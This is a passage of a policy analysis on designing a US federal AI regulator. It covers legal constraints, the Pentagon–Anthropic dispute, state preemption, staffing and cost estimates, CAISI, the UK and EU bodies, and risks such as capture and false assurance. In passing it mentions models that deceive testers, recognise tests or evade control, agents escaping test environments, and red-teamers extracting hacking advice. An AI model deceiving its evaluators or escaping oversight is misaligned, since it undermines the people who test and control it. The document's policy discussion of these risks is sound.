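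Frazier would also divide the work among several private bodies, each under an existing agency. One for hacking risks could answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would define which models count as frontier and set a minimum standard for all the tests. Only federal agencies could demand evidence, impose penalties or block a release, except that a private body could do so if a federal agency promptly reviewed its decision. Competition among the private bodies might produce better testing methods, and comparing their results could show which ones were too lenient.

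This plan makes good use of health officials' knowledge of viruses. It works less well for models that deceive their testers or evade human control, because no sector regulator covers those dangers. CAISI would have to take on that work or leave it undone. Several bodies would also compete for the same few skilled testers, and each would need access to unreleased models, which would give thieves more places to steal them from. A developer that retrained a model to remove a hacking skill might have to repeat the biological tests as well. With about five American frontier developers to examine, one federal body that hires specialist testers for each danger would probably work better than several parallel organisations.

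### What courts and juries would decide

Whatever form Congress chooses, courts will examine the agency's reading of its own statute more closely than they once did. For forty years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, judges accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a law means, although they may find the agency's view persuasive. Sharma and Rozenshtein's *Regulatory Approaches to AI Liability* (2024) predicts that the change will bring more legal challenges and longer uncertainty for agencies that regulate AI. It also says that courts increasingly demand explicit permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of great political or economic importance.

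Suppose a statute covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a company trains a small model on the answers of a much larger one. The agency might want to count the larger model's computation too. Before 2024, a court would probably have accepted that reading if it was reasonable. Since *Loper Bright*, the court would choose the reading it considered best, perhaps two years after the model came out. Congress can avoid much of this uncertainty and delay by authorizing the agency to define "frontier model" by rule, within statutory limits. *Loper Bright* still allows Congress to delegate this explicitly, and a court would then mainly check that the agency had stayed within those limits and explained its decision.

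Some of the agency's fines may require a jury trial. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court considered a $300,000 penalty that the SEC had imposed on a hedge fund manager for fraud after a hearing before its own judge. The Court held that he had a right to a jury trial because the penalty was meant to punish him and the charge closely resembled an old common-law claim. The ruling clearly threatens any plan to let an AI agency fine developers in-house for lying about their models. It is less clear whether the agency could do so for breaches of new technical rules, such as one on isolating test environments. In 1977 the Court let a workplace safety agency impose penalties of that kind without a jury, and *Jarkesy* did not overrule that decision.

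The careful design is to require the agency to sue in federal court for large fines but let it issue corrective orders itself. An order to repair a test environment is meant to prevent harm rather than to punish, so it is much less likely than a fine to require a jury. Letting the agency issue these orders also makes sense because an unsafe test has to stop within hours, and a trial can take years. Large fines would be slow to impose, but they would still deter a company that expected to be in business at the time of the verdict.

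### When the government is also a customer

The government buys AI from the companies it would regulate, and a president could use a regulator's powers to win a contract dispute. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests how this might happen. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. An appeals court voted two to one to uphold the designation in September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

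Anthropic argued that current models are too unreliable to run weapons without human control, and that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. The Pentagon held that it should be free to use a product for any lawful purpose, and that elected officials and the law, not a supplier, should set the limits of military action. The government also argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, and the appeals court's majority agreed. But in August a federal court in California had found a parallel designation under another law to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reported that the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

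The Pentagon has a strong case for choosing a supplier that accepts its terms, because a commander can't depend on a model that its maker might alter during an operation. But refusing to buy a product is much milder than stopping its sale to everyone else. If an AI agency could suspend a developer's certificate, a president in a dispute like this one could tell the agency's head to find a safety problem, and fire them if they refused. There is just as real a danger that the agency would overlook faults in a model because the armed forces had come to rely on it.

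Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator that the White House controls. The argument is serious because, after *Slaughter*, Congress can no longer protect the regulator's head from removal by the president. But outside auditors cannot stop a dangerous test at a company that ignores them. Amodei, whose company had the most reason to fear a politically controlled regulator, still asked for a federal agency that could block releases.

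Congress can combine the two by making outside technical findings a condition of the agency's orders. Independent testers would examine the model and publish as much of their evidence as security allowed, and the agency would have to respond to that evidence before acting. An official who wanted to punish a company or clear a favoured one would have to contradict the testers in public. The statute could also forbid the agency to consider a developer's contract terms, require it to record every contact with officials who buy AI, and give the developer a court hearing within days. In an emergency, the agency could act first and obtain the findings afterwards. These rules would not stop a determined president, but they would give a judge a record to examine.

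### A federal minimum or a single national rule

Congress must also decide what happens to state laws. Under a federal minimum standard, states may add stricter rules, as they do with the minimum wage. Under full preemption, the federal rule replaces state rules on the same subject. If federal law gave developers 72 hours to report an incident and California required reports within 24, California's deadline would stand under a minimum standard but not under full preemption.

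Developers have a good argument for one national rule on training, because they usually train a model once for the whole country. The strictest state can therefore end up regulating everyone, including people who cannot vote there. Two states might also make incompatible demands, and a federal minimum would not resolve the conflict.

The June 2026 draft of what became the FRONTIER Act tried to confine preemption to this problem. For three years, it would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model, but not laws on the use of AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could still enforce the standards. Brad Carson of ARI objected that the draft would turn a floor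 into a ceiling and stop states from dealing with new harms. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said a national standard should protect people at least as much as it preempts.

The line between development and use is also less clear than the draft implies. A state might prohibit chatbots from encouraging children to harm themselves. That is a rule about use, but a developer may have to retrain its model to comply, so its lawyers could argue that the rule regulates development. Congress could reduce such disputes by listing the subjects it preempts, such as audits of frontier developers, instead of using a general phrase.

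*Slaughter* strengthens the case for keeping some state authority. A president can fire the head of a federal AI agency but cannot fire a state attorney general, so state enforcement would continue even if the agency stopped doing its job. The timing of preemption also matters because, if a three-year preemption period began the day a law passed and federal audits took 18 months to start, half the period would pass without state or federal audits.

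Under a workable compromise, each state rule on frontier development would lapse only when an equivalent federal rule took effect, and would return if the agency repealed or suspended that rule. Developers would have a single rule for training while the federal rule was in force. State attorneys general could enforce the federal rule in court, as they already can with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's rules.

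## Staffing and funding the agency

An agency with strong powers can still fail if its staff cannot find faults that a developer's own engineers have missed. Overseeing five frontier developers would take roughly 130 to 220 people, a small staff for a federal regulator. The main difficulty is hiring them, because the best candidates can earn many times a federal salary at the companies they would oversee.

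### The expertise it needs

| Expertise | What the agency needs it for | Could sector regulators borrow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | Finding out what a model can do, even if it recognises the test | Yes, both the testers and their tests |
| Machine-learning engineering | Building software that brings out a model's full ability; reading training records | Yes |
| Computer security | Checking that test environments are isolated and weights are hard to steal | Yes, for systems built on a shared model |
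| Biology and chemistry | Judging whether an answer would really help someone make a weapon | Seldom; the agency would borrow most of these experts itself |
| Economics | Measuring concentration and dependence; estimating what an order would cost users | Yes, especially data on who relies on which model |
| Investigation | Preserving records and interviewing staff after an incident | Yes, if the fault began with the developer |
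| Law | Writing rules and orders that hold up in court | No, because each regulator enforces its own statute |

Evaluating AI models is slow. According to IFP, a think tank on innovation policy, testers may have to search hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning for signs that it solved a problem by brute force, or failed only because the question was flawed. An agency that skipped this step could conclude that a model is safe because of a flawed test.

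Tests also go out of date. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told the British Parliament that the hacking tasks frontier models could reliably complete had doubled in length every five months since late 2024. At that rate, the tasks become about five times as long in a year, so some staff would have to write new tests continually.

Lending testers to other regulators would take little staff time. A bank examiner who suspected the hidden-text trick could borrow two testers for a month to learn whether the fault lay in the model or in the bank's own software. If twelve regulators each did this once a year, the work would take 96 person-weeks, or about two full-time employees' time. The agency could count less on borrowing security experts in return, because the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which shares responsibility for the government's classified tests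 of AI models, has lost a third of its staff under the Trump administration, according to the Brennan Center.

### How many people it would take

Suppose five developers each release six models a year and the agency evaluates all 30. If each evaluation takes ten specialists four weeks, the work totals 1,200 person-weeks a year. At 46 working weeks a year, the agency would need about 26 full-time specialists for testing. This number depends heavily on the release rate and the depth of testing.

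| What the agency does | Person-weeks a year | Full-time testers |
|---|---|---|
| 30 evaluations by ten specialists for four weeks | 1,200 | 26 |
| 60 evaluations of the same kind | 2,400 | 52 |
| 30 quick checks by five specialists for two weeks | 300 | 7 |
| 30 deep evaluations by 40 specialists for four weeks | 4,800 | 104 |
| Ten deep evaluations and 20 quick checks | 1,800 | 39 |

The last option is probably the most sensible, because many releases are smaller or cheaper versions of a model the testers already know. The deep evaluations use more people rather than more time because a longer evaluation would overrun a thirty-day review like the one in the June 2026 order.

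Staffing for the average workload would leave the agency short of testers when releases cluster. If the 30 releases fall at random through the year, three or more four-week evaluations will overlap about 40% of the time, and 26 testers can fully staff only two. A staff of 40 could handle four at once and would fall short about 8% of the time. The agency could also keep outside specialists on contract for busy months.

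Thirty evaluations a year would be a demanding pace. The UK AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 advanced models, according to the annual report of DSIT, the British technology department, but that took more than two years. Testing models that developers keep for internal use would add to the workload.

Testers would be a minority of the staff. IFP's cost model for CAISI includes $24.6 million a year for developing tests and standards, and $13.7 million for running tests and monitoring the field. At that ratio, 26 testers would need about 47 colleagues to write the tests. Two inspectors for each developer, ten people for incident reports and investigations, fifteen lawyers and five economists would bring the total to 113. One manager or support worker for every seven of these staff would bring it to about 129.

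IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, including benefits and office costs. It adds 10% for other overheads, then 10% of the new total for contractors and 8% for computing. On these assumptions, 129 people would cost about $59 million a year. If the agency evaluated all 30 models in depth, it would need about 218 people and $99 million. IFP's own estimates are $26 million for a minimal CAISI and $84 million for one that could do all its present jobs, none of which is regulatory.

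### Three bodies that already do part of the work

| | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 30 | About 100 | More than 140, with 71 in its two enforcement units |
| Money | $10 million to $15 million a year | Roughly $80 million to $90 million a year | Part of the European Commission's budget |
| Power over developers | None | None | Can demand information, order fixes, withdraw models and impose fines |
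| Access to models | By agreement with five developers | By agreement | By legal right |

#### CAISI and the House bill

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. It deleted the announcement a few days later at the White House's request, according to Gold's CNN article *‘It feels like early COVID’*. The White House also told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of meetings with other agencies.

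The office lacks influence and stable leadership more than technical skill. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* credits it with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. CAISI seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the export order of June 2026, but its findings apparently had little influence on the decision. In April, the White House had removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor resigned within months, and the head of NIST is now acting director.

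In June, CAISI also stopped publishing its assessments of models. In a letter, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) asked two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's leaders to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that the White House could soften CAISI's findings to please the industry, while others expect CAISI to gain prominence and perhaps money, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Some of CAISI's work still reaches the public through partners. In October, the data company Scale AI published a test of chemistry risks that it had developed with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

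The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), a House bill from June, would establish the office in law, so that an administration could not close it on its own. The bill authorises $20 million a year, less than the $27 million the president requested for 2027. Testing would remain voluntary, and the office would have no regulatory or enforcement power. The director could publish evaluations but would not have to, so the office could continue to withhold them. The arrangement would expire after five years.

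One clause bars federal, state and local governments from using information a developer gives the office as a basis for regulating the related activity. This protection should make companies more open with the testers. But if the testers learned from a developer's records that its test environment was unsafe, no agency could base a corrective order on those records. Congress would have to rewrite the clause before giving CAISI binding powers.

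The House science committee approved the bill unanimously. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the funding "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to provide $100 million a year, but withdrew it because he could not yet say how much the office needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The estimates above suggest that $100 million would be enough for a regulator that tested every major model in depth, and that $20 million would not pay for even IFP's minimal CAISI.

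#### The UK AI Security Institute

The British institute also relies on cooperation but has had far more support. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts its government backing at £360 million, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million in October.

The institute says it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Its testers needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. They share their results with the developer, which tries to fix the problems. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April, the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access, and it published its findings six days later. Transformer noted that the safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found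 by the British institute and none found by CAISI.

This is good evidence that a testing body can improve models without legal powers. But developers choose what to show the institute, which doesn't learn how they train their leading models and cannot make them fix anything. Its record therefore supports spending more on CAISI, but it isn't an argument against inspecting a company's own test environments, where the escapes of July 2026 began.

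#### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office is the nearest working example of a central regulator for models, with other authorities regulating their uses. Its powers over general-purpose models, roughly what this field calls foundation models, took effect on 2 August 2026. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), the office can demand documents, get access to models and evaluate them, order corrective measures, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). For a company with annual sales of $65 billion, 3% is nearly $2 billion.

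The office began cautiously. Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent its first formal requests on 24 August. More than 30 companies received them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Forkast interprets them as an effort to collect evidence before punishing anyone. In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) described this remark in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* as a new step in response to actual incidents. The office has shown that it can ask questions with legal force, but its ability to get a dangerous model repaired is still largely untested.

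A right to documents is also of little use to an office that doesn't know what to ask for. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face intrusion from a company's blog post. The office has since opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models. But the act is written mainly for models that companies offer in Europe, so it is unclear how far it applies to one that stays inside a Californian laboratory.

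The office's safety unit had 36 people just before the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* gives a figure of more than 40, most of them with technical backgrounds. A second unit handles regulation and compliance. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported that the Commission expects about 40 more posts across the two units in 2027, which would bring their total staff to about 111. That is close to the smaller estimate for an American agency, although the European units also enforce rules on other subjects.

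National authorities supervise most uses of AI, and they are behind schedule. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their point of contact. The EU has also postponed its main rules on high-risk uses until December 2027 and August 2028. Europe therefore has a working regulator for models before it has most of the regulators for uses. The United States already has regulators for uses but lacks one for models, which is probably an easier problem to fix because the regulators for uses are the larger and more varied part of the system.

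A 2026 amendment, summarised by the European Parliament, has already moved the boundary between regulating models and regulating their uses. It gives the AI Office sole responsibility for an AI system if the same company or group also built the general-purpose model it uses, although national authorities keep responsibility for some systems that have their own specialised supervision. This makes sense for a product like ChatGPT, because OpenAI can fix a fault in either the chatbot or the model. An American statute would need a similar rule, with an exception for products such as medical devices.

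### Pay and hiring

IFP's cost model uses a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025. The British institute pays about the same to everyone except its senior leaders, up to £145,000. Many of its staff have turned down packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies, and some call the job a government "tour of duty". An office of 100 people can evidently be filled by the minority who will accept lower pay to serve the public. But these people want their work to matter, and CAISI has had trouble offering them work that does. It has also lost staff.

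Congress can make exceptions to the federal pay scale. The House bill would let the Commerce Department hire up to 15 experts outside the usual rules and pay them as much as the vice president's official salary, roughly $290,000. Obernolte wanted to remove the limit of 15. An agency of 129 people would soon reach that limit, since nearly every test team needs at least one senior specialist. Congress has already let the SEC and the main bank regulators set their own, higher pay scales, and it could do the same here. Raising the pay of 30 senior employees from $195,200 to $400,000 would add about $6 million a year, a tenth of the smaller budget. The companies would still pay more, but more people could afford to spend a few years in government.

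SCSP compared four ways to staff an AI regulator. Permanent employees build up knowledge inside the government and have the fewest conflicts of interest, but they cost more and may lose touch with a fast-moving field. Fellows on rotation from companies and universities bring recent experience, but developers may hesitate to show an unreleased model to someone who will soon work for a rival. Part-time contractors are cheaper still but raise the same concern, and there may not be enough of them. A federally funded research centre, a private non-profit that works mainly for the government, offers lasting expertise with fewer conflicts but may not save money.

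Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid with only five developers to recruit from. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the British institute, sold his stake in Anthropic after he joined, and the company's value has since risen from about $4 billion to as much as $900 billion. A federal criminal law bars American officials from working on matters in which they have a financial interest, and those who sell shares to comply can usually postpone the capital gains tax. But recruits from private companies often cannot sell their shares quickly. The agency would have to keep them away from their former employer's models until they sold, which could exclude them from a fifth or more of its testing work.

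A workable mix would use permanent employees for inspections and orders, and fellows mainly for writing tests. The government should pay the fellows itself, because someone still on a developer's payroll has a reason to protect that developer. A Senate bill, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, would extend NIST's authority to hire critical technical experts through 2035 and add rules and audits for temporary fellows (congress.wiki, 2026).

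Transformer attributed Burns's removal from CAISI partly to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic, his former employer. If an agency rejected everyone who had worked for a company in dispute with the president, it would lose many of the people best able to examine that company's models.

### National laboratories and secure computing

The agency would not need to employ its own weapons scientists, because the Energy Department's national laboratories have chemists, biologists and nuclear physicists with security clearances. IFP expects CAISI to develop tests in these fields with the Energy and Homeland Security departments. Two or three scientists at the agency could agree on the questions with a laboratory and interpret its answers. Because the laboratories have other customers, the agency would need a written agreement guaranteeing their time during a thirty-day review.

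The agency's computing needs depend on where it runs its tests. IFP's 8% allowance for computing comes to about $4 million a year in the smaller budget, enough to rent about 180 H100 chips around the clock if each costs $2.50 an hour. OpenAI had nearly 10,000 times that much computing power at the end of 2025. The agency could use 180 chips to run open-weight models and try out new tests, but it would have to examine the largest closed models on the developers' machines.

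Classified tests need separate, secure machines, which cost more. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* has called for a rapid expansion of secure computing for sensitive government work. A regulator that tests AI systems for dangerous skills could also let one escape. Narayan's statement to Parliament listed the AI Security Institute itself among the organisations whose AI agents had acted beyond what their operators intended. The regulator should therefore meet the isolation rules it sets for developers, and an outside body should inspect it.

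### Taxpayers or industry fees

Congress could fund the agency with an annual appropriation, fees from developers, or both. The FDA has charged drug companies for reviews since 1992. The fee for a new drug application with clinical data is more than $4 million, and fees from all the industries the FDA regulates provide nearly half of its budget of about $7 billion. The drug fees paid for more reviewers, and reviews became much faster. But the law on drug fees expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its performance targets with the companies that pay the fees.

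The Nuclear Regulatory Commission must recover nearly all of its budget from the companies it licenses, apart from some excluded activities. In 2024, fees covered more than four-fifths of its budget of about $940 million. The commission charges a little over $300 for each hour its staff spend on an application and about $5 million a year for each working power reactor. Hourly billing makes a regulator's questions expensive for a new company, and in 2024 Congress ordered a much lower hourly rate for companies developing advanced reactors.

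A charge per evaluation would be a poor way to fund an AI agency. Spreading $59 million over 30 models gives about $2 million each, which would hardly matter to Anthropic but might to a small developer. The agency would also earn less whenever it persuaded a company to delay a release. An annual levy on AI revenue avoids both problems. The same $59 million is less than 0.06% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined annualized revenue of about $105 billion. If the levy were based on the previous year's revenue, an order halting a company's sales would not immediately cut the agency's income.

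A statutory levy would be mandatory, unlike dues to a voluntary body, which a developer could avoid by leaving. The money could go to the Treasury, with Congress deciding each year how much the agency may spend, so that no developer could bargain over its own contribution. Congress should probably still use general taxes to pay for writing the tests, in line with the separation of funding that Nguyen and colleagues proposed.

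Fees would not protect the agency from politicians. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve instead of annual appropriations, yet in 2025 Congress cut the maximum it may draw by almost half. A president can also leave posts empty or forbid staff to publish, however much money the agency has. The agency would also need an appropriation for at least its first year, because it could not charge fees until it had written the rules for them.

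## What speaks against creating an agency

A new agency could do more harm than good even if a few developers control the frontier, essential services depend on their models and existing law leaves a gap. Critics on both the left and the right warn of this. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Swanson, in *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, calls a centralised partnership between government and "Big AI" the "ultimate threat" and would rather rely on competition. Several of the objections are specifically to licensing, so it helps to ask which of an agency's powers would cause the damage.

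### Capture

The R Street Institute argues that regulatory capture is most likely at an agency that makes rules for a single industry, because the agency and the companies both prefer to avoid disruption. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that the risk is higher where technology changes fast, companies know much more than officials, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Frontier AI fits this description unusually well. An AI regulator's staff would deal with the same five developers for years, depend on them for information, and probably look to them for their next jobs.

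The most detailed study of how companies might capture a regulator is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, for which Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024. They count industry influence as capture only if it produces a policy that harms the public. Agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials think about, came up in 15 interviews, lobbying in 13, and companies' control over information in 9. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue about technical details because they have better data than officials do. Most of the experts did not think that capture had already happened, but some expected more staff to move between government and industry once there were rules to interpret.

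These experts mostly feared weak rules, or none at all. Only three talked about companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them thought that barriers to entry hardly mattered "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". David Sacks had the opposite fear. The Washington Examiner quoted him accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". The companies' record up to 2025 mostly supports the experts. *AI companies’ policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025) found that every American frontier company opposed strong regulation to some degree. But another of the three had reasoned that developers weren't yet making enough money to care about keeping rivals out, and that is no longer true. Anthropic's chief executive has also since asked for an agency that could block models.

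*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) found 249 cases that fit patterns of corporate capture in 100 articles about European AI legislation and three international summits. One of the most common patterns was the claim that regulation stifles innovation. The claim can be sincere and is sometimes correct, so the total is better evidence of what companies and politicians say than of how often companies get their way.

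Groups other than AI companies also have an interest in influencing the regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the income of lawyers, teachers, health companies and media firms, who might all press a central regulator to protect them. This is a good reason to keep the agency away from ordinary uses of AI. A bar association, for example, would gain little from influencing an agency that only checked whether models can break into computers or help someone build a weapon.

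Companies can also influence the government without an agency. In May 2026, Trump postponed an order on voluntary reviews of new models after a phone call from Sacks. An official told Lawfare that the call "derailed it". Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies build competing models, reportedly made similar calls (Fortune, *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order*, 2026). An agency proposing the same reviews as a rule would have had to invite public comments and answer the important ones, or a court could have struck the rule down.

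A captured AI agency would probably write rules that match what the largest developers already do, and would rarely issue a corrective order against any of them. The best protection against capture is a team of testers who can check developers' claims independently.

### Costs that fall on small developers

An agency that Congress created because the AI market was concentrated could make it more concentrated, because the cost of complying with its rules could hurt small developers most. Suppose that audits, lawyers and security staff cost every developer $10 million a year. One developer has revenue of $65 billion, another has $50 million, and both would otherwise make a profit of 15%. The large company's profit would fall from $9.75 billion to $9.74 billion, while the small company's profit of $7.5 million would become a loss of $2.5 million.

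Something like this happened in Europe after the EU began to enforce its privacy law in May 2018. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that within a week, websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for their European visitors. The sites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. Most of the effect had faded by the end of the year, but it lasted among advertising suppliers.

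Licensing can shut newcomers out completely. From 1938, an airline needed permission from the Civil Aeronautics Board to fly passengers between states. *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), an opinion column in The Alpena News, notes that in 40 years the board never approved a new trunk carrier (a major long-distance airline). Between 1950 and 1974, it received 79 applications to enter the market and granted none. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas did not need the board's permission, and they charged much lower fares. The board could protect the established airlines because it could refuse entry to new ones. An agency that only registered and inspected AI developers could burden a newcomer but not refuse it entry.

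The burden would also be small if the rules covered only big spenders. At the FRONTIER Act's spending threshold for "large" developers, about $333 million a year, $10 million is 3% of a company's AI spending. The cost of chips and researchers would keep out far more newcomers than the cost of compliance. Entrenchment is therefore a strong objection to a licence that every developer needs, but a fairly weak one to rules that start at this level. Congress could monitor entrenchment by having the agency publish compliance costs by company size and count how many new developers reach the frontier.

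### Delay and the record of nuclear licensing

Nobody may build a power reactor in the United States without the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's approval. In 2012 the commission authorised construction of new reactors for the first time since 1978. Two of them, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, began commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late. The project cost roughly $35 billion, compared with an original estimate of $14 billion.

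The commission's critics blame much of this record on licensing. Pielke estimates in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that a company pays $50 million to $100 million in fees before it starts building, and that the review takes six years on average and sometimes more than ten. On a $10 billion plant, the fees are at most 1% of the cost, so the years of waiting are probably the greater burden. Rules can also change while a project is under way. In 2009, the commission required designers of new reactors to assess the effects of a large aircraft hitting one, although it acknowledged that "adequate protection" of the public did not depend on the rule. The American Nuclear Society's *Root cause of Vogtle and VC Summer delays* traces much of the trouble at Vogtle and at an abandoned South Carolina project to this change.

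Other researchers attribute more of the high cost of nuclear plants to construction. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, by Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, draws on five decades of data and attributes over half of the rapid rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors, such as supervising workers on site. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of the increase. McMahon's *3 reasons nuclear power plants are more expensive in the West* reports that plants cost $3,000 to $4,000 per kilowatt in South Korea, China and the United Arab Emirates and more than $8,000 in the West. A contributor to the MIT study behind these figures recommended better construction management. The National Academies' *Laying the Foundation for New and Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (2023) also treats project management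 and construction as a central problem.

The two explanations overlap, because workers need more supervision when inspectors demand more paperwork. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 5*, the Atomic Energy Commission's 1973 cost review listed regulatory changes and licensing delays alongside late equipment, scarce skilled labour and inflation. Regulation therefore seems to have caused a real part of the increase, but the evidence does not show that it caused all of it.

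Strict nuclear regulation also followed a period of close ties between the regulator and the industry. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) describes how electric utilities, the Atomic Energy Commission and its congressional committee all benefited from the status quo until new public interest groups and ambitious politicians broke up the arrangement in the 1970s. An AI agency captured by industry might likewise become too cautious after its first scandal.

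Delay is mainly an argument against a licensing agency. An understaffed one will delay releases even if nobody there is especially cautious, whereas an understaffed inspectorate will miss faults. Signs of delay would include reviews that take longer every year and developers releasing models abroad first. A deadline for reviews helps, but Congress has to decide what happens when the agency misses it. Automatic approval would let dangerous models through whenever the testers were busy, and automatic refusal would bring back the delay. Automatic approval is the better choice if the agency can still order repairs afterwards.

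### False assurance and the 737 MAX

An ineffective agency can be worse than none if people trust its approval and stop checking for themselves. The AI Now Institute warns that FDA-style approval for AI could become "check-box certification", in which companies complete the required steps without making their systems safer.

Boeing's 737 MAX is the best-known recent case of misplaced trust in a certificate. The Federal Aviation Administration has long let manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work, because it has too few engineers and the manufacturers know their aircraft best. Boeing therefore paid the people who judged, on the government's behalf, whether its designs met the rules. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure.

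The MAX had new software that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically, and it relied on a single sensor at a time. During development, Boeing increased how far the software could move the horizontal tail, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. The federal officials who decided what pilots had to learn did not know about the change, and they agreed to leave the software out of the pilots' manual. A House committee that investigated the crashes reported in 2020 that some of the Boeing employees representing the government had not passed on important facts they knew. Foreign regulators had largely relied on the American certificate, so the mistake affected airlines around the world.

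A certificate for a foundation model could spread a mistake even more widely. A hospital, a bank and a water company might all skip their own trials of the model because they see that it has federal approval. The danger is greatest where the people who check the model work for its developer, as the FRONTIER Act's verifiers would. Even an agency without licensing powers could create this danger, since users could read too much into any official test result.

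In 2020, Congress required aircraft manufacturers to disclose more about systems like the one on the MAX, and required the government to approve the individual manufacturer employees who act on its behalf. An AI law could likewise require developers to report any important change they make to a model after testing. The agency could repeat some of the verifiers' tests without warning. Instead of declaring a model safe, it could also publish what its testers tried and found, for example that they spent six hours trying to get hacking advice and failed. The agency should worry if a verifier passes every model it examines, especially if some of those models later cause incidents.

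### Rules that go out of date

In February 2008, Congress told the Department of Transportation to write a rule within three years that would help drivers see behind their cars. In 2014, the department issued the rule, which in practice requires backup cameras. All new cars had to comply by May 2018, ten years after the law. Cameras became cheaper and better in that time, but they still served the same purpose.

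AI changes much faster. If the pace the British government measured continues, models will be able to complete hacking tasks about 28 times as long after two years. The R Street Institute notes that developers update their systems weekly or even daily, and expects many audits to be obsolete before anyone finishes them.

Existing law has the same problem, often worse. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) compare current policy to software that programmers have patched for years instead of rewriting. Each patch makes the next one harder, because the government keeps applying laws that Congress wrote for other industries. They propose a new expert agency as part of rewriting that policy.

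To keep such an agency up to date, Congress could specify only the dangers and the agency's powers in the statute and let the agency replace its tests. Each test would lapse after a year unless the staff renewed it. Developers could not then be sure which tests their models would have to pass the following year. That uncertainty matters much more under licensing, where a new test can keep a finished product off the market. If every new model passes, or if the most capable ones fall below the threshold, the agency is probably using an outdated test.

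### Competition with China

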